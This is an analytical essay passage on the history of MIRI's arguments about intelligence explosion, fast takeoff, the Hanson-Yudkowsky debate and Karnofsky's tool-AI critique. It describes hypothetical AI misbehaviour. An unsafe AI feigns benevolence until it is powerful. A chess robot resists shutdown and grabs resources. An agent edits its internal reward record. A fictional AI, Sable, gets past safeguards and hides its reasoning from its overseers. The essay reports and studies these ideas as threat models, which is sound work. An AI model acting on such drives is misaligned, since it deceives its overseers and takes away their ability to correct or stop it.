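Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that improvements might get harder to find as the easiest ones ran out. They said the pace of an intelligence explosion was hard to estimate, but they expected it to be fast. Yudkowsky gave his main reasons for expecting this in a 2008 debate. The summary stresses a different reason, an overhang, meaning a stock of unused resources that an AI could exploit at once. If software is the main obstacle to powerful AI, by the time someone writes the right program there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

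The Singularity Institute worried that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

This step depends on speed, and self-improvement is only one possible source of it. Suppose a company owns a thousand times as much computing power as its new AI requires. It could run a thousand copies the same day, even if nobody had improved the program. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the example of a brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running at a million times normal speed. It would do about twelve days of thinking every second. (The FAQ says 31 years, but that would require a speed-up of a billion.) People would struggle to keep up with such a mind even if it never got cleverer. Self-improvement adds the possibility that the gains continue after the spare hardware runs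 out.

A slow human response might not matter if a machine could respond instead. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, said he would like to see work on "tripwires". These would be automatic mechanisms, hidden from the AI, that shut it down if its behaviour departed from the norm. A tripwire could be fast enough, but it would help only if the AI did something recognisably wrong before it became too strong to shut down.

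### Safe while weak, dangerous when strong

An AI can pass its early tests without deception and still behave differently once it is more powerful, because it then has more ways to pursue the same goal. MIRI gives the example of a machine whose goal is to maximise human happiness. While it is weak, the best it can do may be to help people in ordinary ways. With enough power, it might find it easier to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

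Yudkowsky made this point in the 2008 chapter against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training AIs to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI with such a motive might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The system would seem to work as long as real smiling people were the only way to get the signal. Hibbard responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He wrote that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, and that it is only a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Hibbard may be right about the terminology, but his reply leaves open how to choose a motive that still works when the means become much more powerful.

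The 2010 summary adds the risk of deliberate deception. An unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve its goals. Such deception would make testing even harder, but the argument also assumes more about the AI. The AI must care about something beyond the test, recognise that people are testing it, and expect a better opportunity later.

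Neither version of the problem requires self-improvement or speed. Human engineers could add the extra strength by training a larger model or giving the old one access to more of the world. But speed makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer chances to notice that the system's behaviour is changing.

### Why a chess robot would want more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the most general account of why an AI might harm people without malice. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defined a "drive" as a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He listed drives towards self-improvement, rational behaviour, self-protection, the preservation of goals, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

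At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more matter, energy and computing time, which would let it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts. The Institute adopted this argument. In Yudkowsky's well-known version, "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else.

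This reasoning applies to any AI that has an open-ended goal and enough ability to pursue it, even if the AI is slow and never improves itself. A slow chess robot would have the same use for the world's electricity as a fast one. But Omohundro also claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would end up with an open-ended goal, whatever its original design, and his argument for that claim relies heavily on self-improvement.

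His reasoning starts from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and end up no better off. A theorem about expected utility implies that an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though maximising a single numerical score, or utility function. Competition in a market or an ecosystem removes only the weaknesses that competitors happen to exploit. A self-improving AI could search its own design for every weakness and remove any worth fixing. In the limit, it would become a consistent maximiser, even if it began as a jumble of rules.

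Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such a system from improving itself. If its designers blocked its access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate agent to do the forbidden calculations. Self-improvement is therefore a conclusion of his argument as well as a premise. A system with goals has a reason to improve itself, and doing so makes it pursue those goals more consistently. The argument assumes that the system has goals and is clever enough to get around the barriers.

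Even a powerful AI with a use for our resources might not attack us to get them. In a critique of the Institute, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky wrote that people are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, yet haven't managed it. He could imagine preferring honest trade with mosquitoes if it were possible. Whether an AI would prefer trade depends on how much stronger than us it was, so this objection applies more strongly to a weak or slowly growing AI.

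### Gandhi and the murder pill

The 2010 summary uses a human example to illustrate the argument that an AI would protect its goals. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to, he would probably refuse, because he would judge the pill by his current values. An AI that can predict the effects of rewriting itself should likewise reject a change that would turn it against its present goals. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that, after a careless change, might devote itself to burning books.

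There are exceptions. Omohundro described three:

- An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for setting the function to zero.
- The function might take up so much storage that deleting rarely used parts would be worthwhile.
- An agent might add a desire for costly revenge and reveal it to others as a deterrent. Omohundro credited this case to the Institute's Carl Shulman.

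He considered the first two unlikely in practice and called the third more interesting.

A related failure occurs when designers define the goal by an internal record instead of by events in the world. If the chess robot's goal is to increase the number of wins in its internal record, it can change the number without winning. Eurisko's rule H59 had done much the same thing when it added its own name to other rules' discoveries. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as events in the world, though the AI would then have to represent those events correctly.

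The Institute's main hope was that a self-improving AI would preserve its goals, but it also saw this as a danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI might have to make a million changes to its code in succession without a single catastrophic error. No human could check them all, but an AI that wanted to stay friendly would check them itself. However, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would preserve the error just as carefully. This led to a separate research problem, which was whether anyone can prove that a system will keep its goals through such changes.

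This step is the most closely tied to self-improvement, since it is about what happens when an AI rewrites itself or builds a successor. But part of it also applies to an AI that never changes its own code, because that AI still has a reason to stop its makers from changing its goals.

Writers still disagree about what the Institute originally feared about self-improvement. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the old argument was that self-improvement would warp an AI's values beyond recognition. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that, as he remembered it, this was never the argument. He said the problem was that nobody knew how to specify the right values, or a process that would arrive at them. The early documents give each of them some support. In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that any design could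 preserve an AI's goals if the AI was stupid enough when it took off. By 2010 he and his colleagues expected goals to be stable once an AI could predict the results of its own changes. On that view, the riskiest period is when an AI can already rewrite itself but can't yet foresee the results.

### The first AI past the threshold

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's default case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops new technology as quickly as physics allows. That AI would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He didn't think this had to be bad. He argued that people are right to fear concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI need not share that tendency. A Friendly AI might act as a kind of operating system for human space, making it physically impossible to harm people without their consent.

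Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter developed this into a more explicit argument about a first-mover effect. He assumed that the first AI to pass some key threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, and could protect humanity from later, hostile AIs if it were friendly. The fate of the world would then depend mainly on how that one AI was built.

The threshold might be the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, but he gave other possibilities. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its rival and so get nanotechnology a few hours earlier. The argument therefore requires a lead that rivals can't close in time, but it doesn't require self-improvement. A three-day lead would matter very little if it took ten years to turn it into power. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the economy.

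The first-mover argument helps explain why the Institute did not simply campaign against AI. If someone was going to build the decisive machine, it was better for a careful team to do it first. But the same reasoning could also encourage everyone to hurry. The 2010 summary warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win, and recommended work on international cooperation to avoid one.

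### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why his organisation, GiveWell, did not recommend donating to the Institute. His most influential objection was that the Institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, when people might build it as a tool.

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and explains the calculation to a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and that almost all existing software already worked as a tool or could easily be made to. Unlike an agent locked in a box, a tool in his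 sense wouldn't be trying to get anything, so it would have no reason to deceive its users, hoard resources or resist being switched off.

He expected the reply that AGI would come from an AI rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He gave three reasons to doubt it. Self-improving algorithms had not led to many intelligence explosions so far. A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and become a better tool. An AI able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be good enough to serve as a powerful tool, which could help people work out how to make agents safe.

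Karnofsky also put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if the Institute built an AI with a formal argument for its friendliness and a hundred of the world's best experts checked that argument. He reasoned that complex plans tend to fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory. If the Institute was right that there would be no second chance, he argued, that was a reason to avoid building such an agent at all.

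Yudkowsky replied the same year that a planning tool would need much of the same safety work as an agent. Karnofsky's sketch of a program seemed to require examining every possible action, which a machine can't do for hard problems. It has to search selectively, and how it searches affects which plans it finds. In Yudkowsky's example, the Rubik's Cube, it took fifteen years after mathematicians proved that some positions need at least 20 moves to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write new programs. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had done this without modifying their own brains, but he thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone would build a superhuman tool that did not improve itself.

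He also thought that explaining the plan, though it sounded harmless, posed a serious difficulty. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence and report that the resulting protein would cure cancer, and perhaps no human could check. If designers then told it to prefer plans that people understand, it would be choosing its output partly for the effect on people's beliefs. A badly chosen measure of understanding could reward it for misleading them. Finally, he disputed that tools were the natural form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval, because waiting for it would be too slow or costly.

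Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool could still be dangerous, but not that it must turn into an agent. Events have supported Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on different points. Language models that mainly answered questions became very capable before they could act reliably on their own, which fits Karnofsky's view that a system can have one of these abilities without the other. But Collier reports that every major AI laboratory explicitly aims to build systems that can form goals and carry out long-term plans. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, but he thought anyone reckless enough to do so was unlikely to use the Institute's theory of friendliness.

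### Whether the danger depends on self-improvement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Collier reviewed, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares, now MIRI's president, call for a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, the kind of restriction that the Institute in 2010 had thought too hard to enforce. According to Collier, the idea of an intelligence explosion, once the centre of the Institute's case, gets only two sentences in the introduction. She considered the idea essential to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, but Yudkowsky told her that he didn't believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

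Harms defended this position in detail. He agreed that MIRI had talked about self-improvement since its early days, and wrote that he and Yudkowsky both still considered an explosion at least somewhat likely. But he called it "*not* load bearing" for the core argument, which is that AIs will acquire goals their makers didn't intend, will find power useful for pursuing them, and will eventually be able to take it. The book's fictional takeover features an AI called Sable that can't improve itself very much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after it controls the planet. According to Harms, the story was written that way to show that the danger did not require an explosion. The book's argument doesn't require a single winner either, and its authors say the story could have involved thousands of superhuman AIs.

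Collier conceded that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion, but she still thought the book needed a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems. In the story, engineers let Sable think for sixteen hours overnight using a new technique. It works out how to influence its own training to gain skills, finds a way past its safeguards, and starts to think in a form that its overseers can't follow. Other readers answered that earlier AIs in the book had also looked for ways to avoid retraining, and that Sable was mainly better at it. Either way, the plot includes a little self-improvement but doesn't need a long chain of it, and a multiplier k well below 1 would be enough.

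Collier and Harms still disagree about how much people could learn from weaker AIs. Collier thinks gradual progress would give people several chances to get things right, because an AI could outperform human experts across a wide range of ability and still be unable to take over the world. It might need laboratory experiments that take a long time however clever it is. Harms agrees that studying weaker systems would help, but he compares the final test to deflecting an asteroid, where people can practice on easier problems but get only one real attempt. He also accepts that the book does not prove extinction is certain.

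Without self-improvement, the Institute's argument can still support the claim that powerful AI would be very dangerous. It has more trouble supporting the claim that disaster is nearly certain, because slower progress would leave more time to discover and correct mistakes. In its recent statements, MIRI still expects rapid progress but no longer emphasizes self-improvement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists five key points for the institute, and none of them mentions self-improvement. The first is that there is no ceiling at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and they cite the game of Go, where in about a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. That is evidence that machines can pass through the human range quickly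 in one game, under human direction, but it doesn't show that they would do the same in AI research.

MIRI's leaders are no less worried than before. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Other people have taken up the Institute's older argument. In November 2026, the economist Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco or on technology blogs centred on whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion to have.

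## The 2008 argument that self-improvement either stalls or explodes

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter left open how fast self-improvement would go once it no longer depended on programmers. He returned to the question in November and December 2008, in a long blog debate with Robin Hanson that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, and that a smooth rise at a pace people could follow was very unlikely.

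### What Yudkowsky claimed

He thought AI would likely undergo a fast, local increase in ability at some point, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far more intelligent than anything else, and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He thought this would probably include full-scale nanotechnology, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround.

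Yudkowsky gave no date and told Hanson that most AIs would not take off this way. He also noted that most critics doubted the "fast" part of the claim, while Hanson doubted the "local" part. The two posts are mainly about speed.

### Five levels

When an engineer designs a bridge, a great deal of earlier work makes the design possible. Evolution built the human brain, people used their brains to develop science, and scientists used its methods to learn about gravity. Yudkowsky sorted this work into five levels:

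| Level | What it covers | Its history in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs the mind | Natural selection, at roughly constant strength |
| Cognitive | The mind's own algorithms, such as those for vision or memory | Improved over a few hundred million years, then stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to discover, such as science | Grew through major insights and fed on itself |
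| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Grew roughly exponentially |
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Grew exponentially, at a rate that rose over the long run |

In human history, progress at the bottom of the table has hardly affected the top, which is why Yudkowsky had called human culture a case of weak self-improvement. He thought people underrate the brain's circuits because introspection doesn't reveal them. To see what happens when those circuits vary, you have to compare a human with a chimpanzee.

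An AI could change this. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an object-level problem, like writing a chess program. But if the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the new algorithm in itself and tackle its next problem with a better memory. By solving an object-level problem, it has redesigned its own mind, which is the job of the metacognitive level. This link from the bottom of the table back to the top is what Yudkowsky meant by recursion.

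One reader asked what "better" would mean in this example, since a new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what it used its memory for and could judge the trade-off. He conceded that without such insight, human programmers would probably do most of the improving. Another reader suspected that an AI's core code would be short and already well optimised, and that most of its mind would be a vast network of learned numbers, which it might be unable to understand or reorganise. This describes today's neural networks fairly well, and it makes replacing one part of a mind harder than the example suggests.

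### Reinvesting the interest

Yudkowsky used bonds to explain what difference the feedback would make. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the owner has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, the new bonds pay interest too, and the total grows exponentially. In general, he wrote, recursion replaces

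y = f(t)

with

dy/dt = f(y).

In the first equation, progress depends only on elapsed time, while in the second, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. For the bond, f multiplies its input by a constant m, so the first equation is the straight line y = m·t and the second is dy/dt = m·y, whose solution, starting from y = 1, is the exponential y = e^(m·t).

For growth to compound, the feedback has to repeat. A later post describes a man earning $100,000 a year who buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and thinks he has discovered the power of recursion. His total earnings after t years rise from $100,000·t to $100,500·t, so they still grow linearly. An optimising compiler that speeds itself up once gets a similar one-time improvement.

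For an AI, the equation would be a chain of equations, since each of the five levels affects the next. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection, at constant strength, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that brains, once roughly constant, had produced exponential or slightly faster growth in technology. He expected an extreme result if the output at the end of the chain determined how fast the mind at the start improved. The AI might soon run out of improvements, as Eurisko did, or each improvement might lead to more until its intelligence grew explosively. A gradual rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow" keyhole.

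He did not think anyone could use such equations to predict the course of a takeoff. He thought they showed why past trends were a poor guide, because the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

### What human evolution suggests

An AI would stall if each gain in intelligence were much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this was the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection works blindly, through small variations on what already exists. If better brains became rapidly harder to find, evolution should have slowed. But it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did human intelligence require a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's, or a hundred times as much computing power. Our brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate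 of our size. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The gaps between species are measured in time, and there is no agreed measure of how much intelligence evolution added in each one. One reader pointed out that conditions may have favoured intelligence only temporarily, and that any species able to wonder about its own rise must have gone through such a period. Another asked whether our ancestors' brains had improved through better design or mostly by getting bigger.

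Yudkowsky acknowledged the loophole that intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, but he thought it contrived. He asked why the easy improvements, if designers used them up first, should run out near the human level instead of far above it. Like his 2002 argument against a ceiling at the human level, this argument doesn't rule out slower progress, because designers can often see which improvements are easy and make those first.

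### Insights and overhangs

Yudkowsky listed several reasons besides the feedback loop to expect a sudden jump in progress, and argued that they did not all have to be true.

One was insight, which he defined as knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover almost every sum they encounter, so they never evolve general addition. A mind that understands addition can do all these sums without learning each case separately.

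For an AI, the most valuable insights would be about intelligence. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to start when an AI could rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as change its own code. He guessed this would happen at around the human level, but said he didn't trust that intuition. He also noted that insights don't repeat in a regular cycle. Repeating the steps that led Newton to calculus wouldn't produce a new calculus twice as powerful. An insight might therefore cause a jump without starting a lasting explosion.

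Another possible source of a jump was a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already had in mind. The AI then either takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or sells a service in such demand that it can rent a huge amount of computing power and use only half of it to pay the bills.

If 10,000 times as much compute made the AI improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. That is still much longer than weeks, so the extra hardware alone would not be enough. But each later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would have a larger effect. Yudkowsky thought this could push the multiplier k from below 1 to above 1.

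How much an AI gains from extra hardware depends on how it searches for solutions. Michael Vassar, one of the commenters, noted that chess players' rankings rise roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a chess program usually needs exponentially more computing time for the same gains. Yudkowsky explained that IBM's Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, searched for regularities in the game. An early self-improving AI might fall somewhere between the two.

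Yudkowsky suspected an overhang in speed too, because chips run so much faster than neurons. If people or AIs learned to write the right program, high-quality thought might suddenly become much faster. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. The leading AI systems of 2026 use vastly more hardware than a desktop. A much more efficient design may still be possible, but it would contribute to a fast takeoff only if an AI could find it quickly.

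### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky took his multiplier k from the 1942 nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago, which he used to show how a small, smooth change in a process can have a dramatic effect. Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and each new layer gave neutrons more chances to split uranium atoms before they escaped. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

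With layer 57 in place, rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium kept the reaction in check. Fermi then had his team pull out the last rod in stages. After each stage, the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k now at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, puts the total increase at about 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

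The delayed neutrons that gave people time to react made up only about 0.6 percent of the total. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky calculated that k was 0.9946 without them, so the reaction could not grow faster than they arrived. If the neutrons released immediately had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the same 16,000-fold increase would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The story shows that a threshold can be easy to miss, but it does not show whether AI research has one. In the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader called Tyrrell doubted that Hanson would dispute anything in it, and added that Fermi had used a precise theory to predict the threshold. In the debate, Hanson claimed to have an established theory, while Yudkowsky mostly offered general warnings that such theories can miss sudden changes.

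The pile also had a nearly constant k, because one uranium atom is much like another. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can't keep making the same improvement to the same line of code, and has to invent a new improvement each time. The AI's k could therefore fall below 1 as it used up the easier improvements.

### How narrow the keyhole is

The growth equation dI/dt = c·I^p can be used to test whether smooth growth requires an exact law of diminishing returns. Ability diverges in finite time only when p is above 1. With c = 1 and a start at I = 1, ability at time 5 is about 58 for p = 0.9, 148 for p = 1 and 1,024 for p = 1.1. By time 9 the values are about 610, 8,100 and 10 billion. The exponent eventually makes a large difference, but growth is smooth for any p from 0 to 1, so it doesn't require a precise value.

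One of Yudkowsky's own examples grows smoothly. In the later post about bonds, the man eventually proposes to hold $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvest 80 percent of the interest. Yudkowsky accepted this as genuine recursion, and the holding grows at 4 percent a year, doubling about every seventeen years. One reader made the same point about the equation dy/dt = m·y, in which m can have any value and no particular value separates fast growth from slow.

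Yudkowsky also seems to have been wrong about weak returns. He told Hanson that with sublinear returns, the version with feedback would be slower than the original, and gave y = log t as one example. His rule turns this into dy/dt = log y. If y starts at 2, it reaches nearly 500 by time 100, compared with 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) without feedback. With feedback, then, even logarithmic returns produce steady growth. The AI would stall completely only if its improvements ran out, or shrank so fast that they added up to a finite total, as they do when k stays below 1.

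Ord allows for a middle outcome, in which recursive self-improvement speeds up progress by some multiple without exploding or quickly fizzling out. By 2013 Yudkowsky was also describing an intermediate case, with k slightly above 1, which he called "intelligence combustion".

Yudkowsky thought history ruled out most of these smooth cases, which would make the keyhole narrow. Under his rule, a process that grows linearly without feedback grows exponentially once feedback is added. If it grows even slightly faster than linearly without feedback, for example as t^1.1, adding feedback makes it reach infinity in a finite time. So if humans with constant brains have already produced exponential growth, an AI with similar returns and an improving brain should explode.

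This argument is much stronger than the general appeal to an exact law, but it assumes that past growth was exponential at a constant level of effort. In a postscript to the first post, Yudkowsky partly withdrew that premise. He still thought that people's resources had grown exponentially, but he wasn't sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history. A reader argued that steady progress within a single field, such as making faster chips, requires exponentially growing investment. If so, the returns to constant effort are much lower than the historical trend suggests.

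### Whether humanity already improves itself

The argument from history also assumes that the past lacked the important feedback loop. Several readers disagreed, most persistently Tim Tyler, who pointed out that chip engineers already use computers to design better computers. He argued that people think with culture and machines as well as with neurons, so improving those tools is a kind of self-improvement. He also thought that intelligence had influenced brain evolution for millions of years, because our ancestors used their brains to choose mates.

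If Tyler was right, Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker. The exponential growth of the past would already be an example of a self-improving process, and AI might just continue that growth at a faster rate.

Yudkowsky agreed that knowledge feeds on itself, but he thought that inventing farming to support more inventors was very different from rewriting one's own source code. Mate choice had strengthened selection for some traits without giving evolution any foresight. He proposed his thought experiment about Intel's engineers as a test for the computer industry. If much faster computers would hardly speed up the engineers' work, as he guessed, the feedback loop was too weak to explain the regular doubling of computing power.

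The test is useful because it replaces a dispute about the word "recursive" with a question about the size of an effect. But it also makes recursion a matter of degree. Yudkowsky distinguished "tremendous" effects from "fractional" ones, and Hanson replied that he didn't know where the line between them was. Humanity might be improving itself weakly now, and people working with AI might do so more strongly later, without a sharp break.

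### Whether a takeoff would suit human timescales

Yudkowsky had another reason for thinking the keyhole was narrow. He saw nothing special about the range of years and decades that matters to people, so he had no reason to expect a takeoff to fall within it. He thought a takeoff on processors running at two billion steps a second would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential steps, which would take just under six days, or more than 10^19, which would take nearly 160 years. If one AI did take more than a century, a faster one would overtake it.

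He called this a naive version of the argument. The range between the two numbers is larger than it sounds. Such a processor could take about 10^27 steps in the age of the universe. If each power of ten from one step up to that number is equally likely, the probability that a takeoff lasts between six days and 160 years is about 15 percent.

There are also reasons to expect a takeoff to fall in that range more often than chance would suggest. One reader noted that humans do all the work of improving an AI at first, and that even a very capable AI would depend on the human economy for a while to build its parts. Training runs and building chip factories also take time, however fast the processors are. Yudkowsky's answer to such delays was that an AI could rewrite its software, take over existing computers and order proteins by post. But that assumes the AI can already make a lot of progress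 without waiting for slow processes.

The same reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he had said that no mathematics would predict its course. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to an asteroid, whose exact path is hard to predict, but estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth is a separate problem. The comparison is fair, but astronomers can calculate the size of that keyhole, and nobody had made the equivalent calculation for AI.

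The gap between stalling and exploding depends partly on how Yudkowsky used the words. He described an AI that needed fifty years to carry out its planned improvements as effectively "flatlined", though many people would call a fifty-year rise to superintelligence a soft takeoff.

### Which paths would count against him

In a post on 3 December, Yudkowsky listed some paths that his analysis allowed and some that it ruled out. His main nightmare was a mind duller than its programmers but much faster. It would reach k > 1, improve itself to the level of a very smart human, gain insight into intelligence and then explode. He also allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own design. He thought this less likely, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened.

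He wrote that he did not expect programmers to keep pushing such an AI smoothly past the smartest humans without it ever gaining insight into its own workings or exploding. He also did not expect a self-modifying AI to climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop.

AI development since 2008 has looked less like the scenario he feared and more like the one he thought less likely, because people did most of the work of improving the models and handed it over only gradually. This is some evidence against the idea that a weak program would suddenly improve itself past everyone else. It is weaker evidence about his prediction for AIs that understand AI research as well as people do, because smooth progress up to that point doesn't show whether progress will stay smooth afterwards.

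## Robin Hanson's economic objection and the replies, 1998–2026

Since 1998, Robin Hanson has forecast that the world economy may one day double in a matter of weeks. He objected to the Singularity Institute's view of who would produce such rapid growth. He expected the gains to come from many people, firms and machines that trade with and copy one another, and he saw little reason to expect one AI project to outgrow all the rest combined.

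If Hanson is right, the first-mover argument is much weaker. A badly designed AI could still do harm, but it would have powerful rivals.

### The 1998 critique of Vinge

As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998.

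Hanson's own comment disputed the claim that smarter machines would build still smarter ones, faster each time. People who believe this, he wrote, often picture a single engineer working to make itself 1 percent smarter. They assume that greater intelligence shortens every task and that each further 1 percent is no harder to gain than the last, which implies that ability reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that engineers make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and computers had made chip designers much more productive without speeding up the regular doubling of computing power, because the designers' work had also become harder.

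He also distinguished a jump in output from a rise in its growth rate. If a faster machine halves the cost of some calculations, the world becomes richer once, but that alone does not make it grow faster afterwards. In the mailing-list message *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up in step with the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that progress had hardly accelerated in the last century, even though computers had become enormously faster. This is good evidence against a simple link between processor speed and growth, but weaker evidence about machines that do the research themselves, since none of those computers did.

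In the same discussion, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of large, easy improvements, when these seemed to be very rare and growth seemed to be social, with the whole economy improving together. He would keep asking this for years. Yudkowsky replied that AI's history consisted of a few big wins among many failures, and gave an early form of the stall-or-explode claim. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, thought the most probable takeoff was very hard but finely distributed, which would make Yudkowsky right that it would be fast and Hanson right that improvement would be spread widely.

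### What explosive growth would require

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson had already asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. His main concern was bottlenecks. Most products need many inputs, so when one becomes very cheap, the others limit the gain. Even free electricity generation would make only a minor difference at first, because most of the price of electricity covers delivery.

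His model makes this more exact. Let s be the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, and let A be the yearly return on the worst project that anyone still funds. With a standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, supply and demand for investment balance when

A = (p − n)/(i − s)

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth and i is the share of a project's return that its investors keep. (This p is unrelated to the growth exponent.) For 1995 Hanson used 3 percent for p, 1.4 percent for n, one half for i and 0.34 for s, which gives a return of 10 percent. If s rose to 0.49, the return would have to be 160 percent, and consumption per person would grow by about 77 percent a year.

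Growth that fast requires even the least attractive funded project to return 160 percent a year. A marvellous invention in one industry wouldn't achieve that. Hanson doubted that any single technology would, though he thought the accumulation of all new technologies might bring the economy to a fast growth mode in about a century and a half.

### Growth in a few long modes

Later that year, Hanson approached the question through history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He combined estimates of world output and population going back two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth described them well. He preferred the version below, which he revised in 2000, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

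| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | not comparable |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
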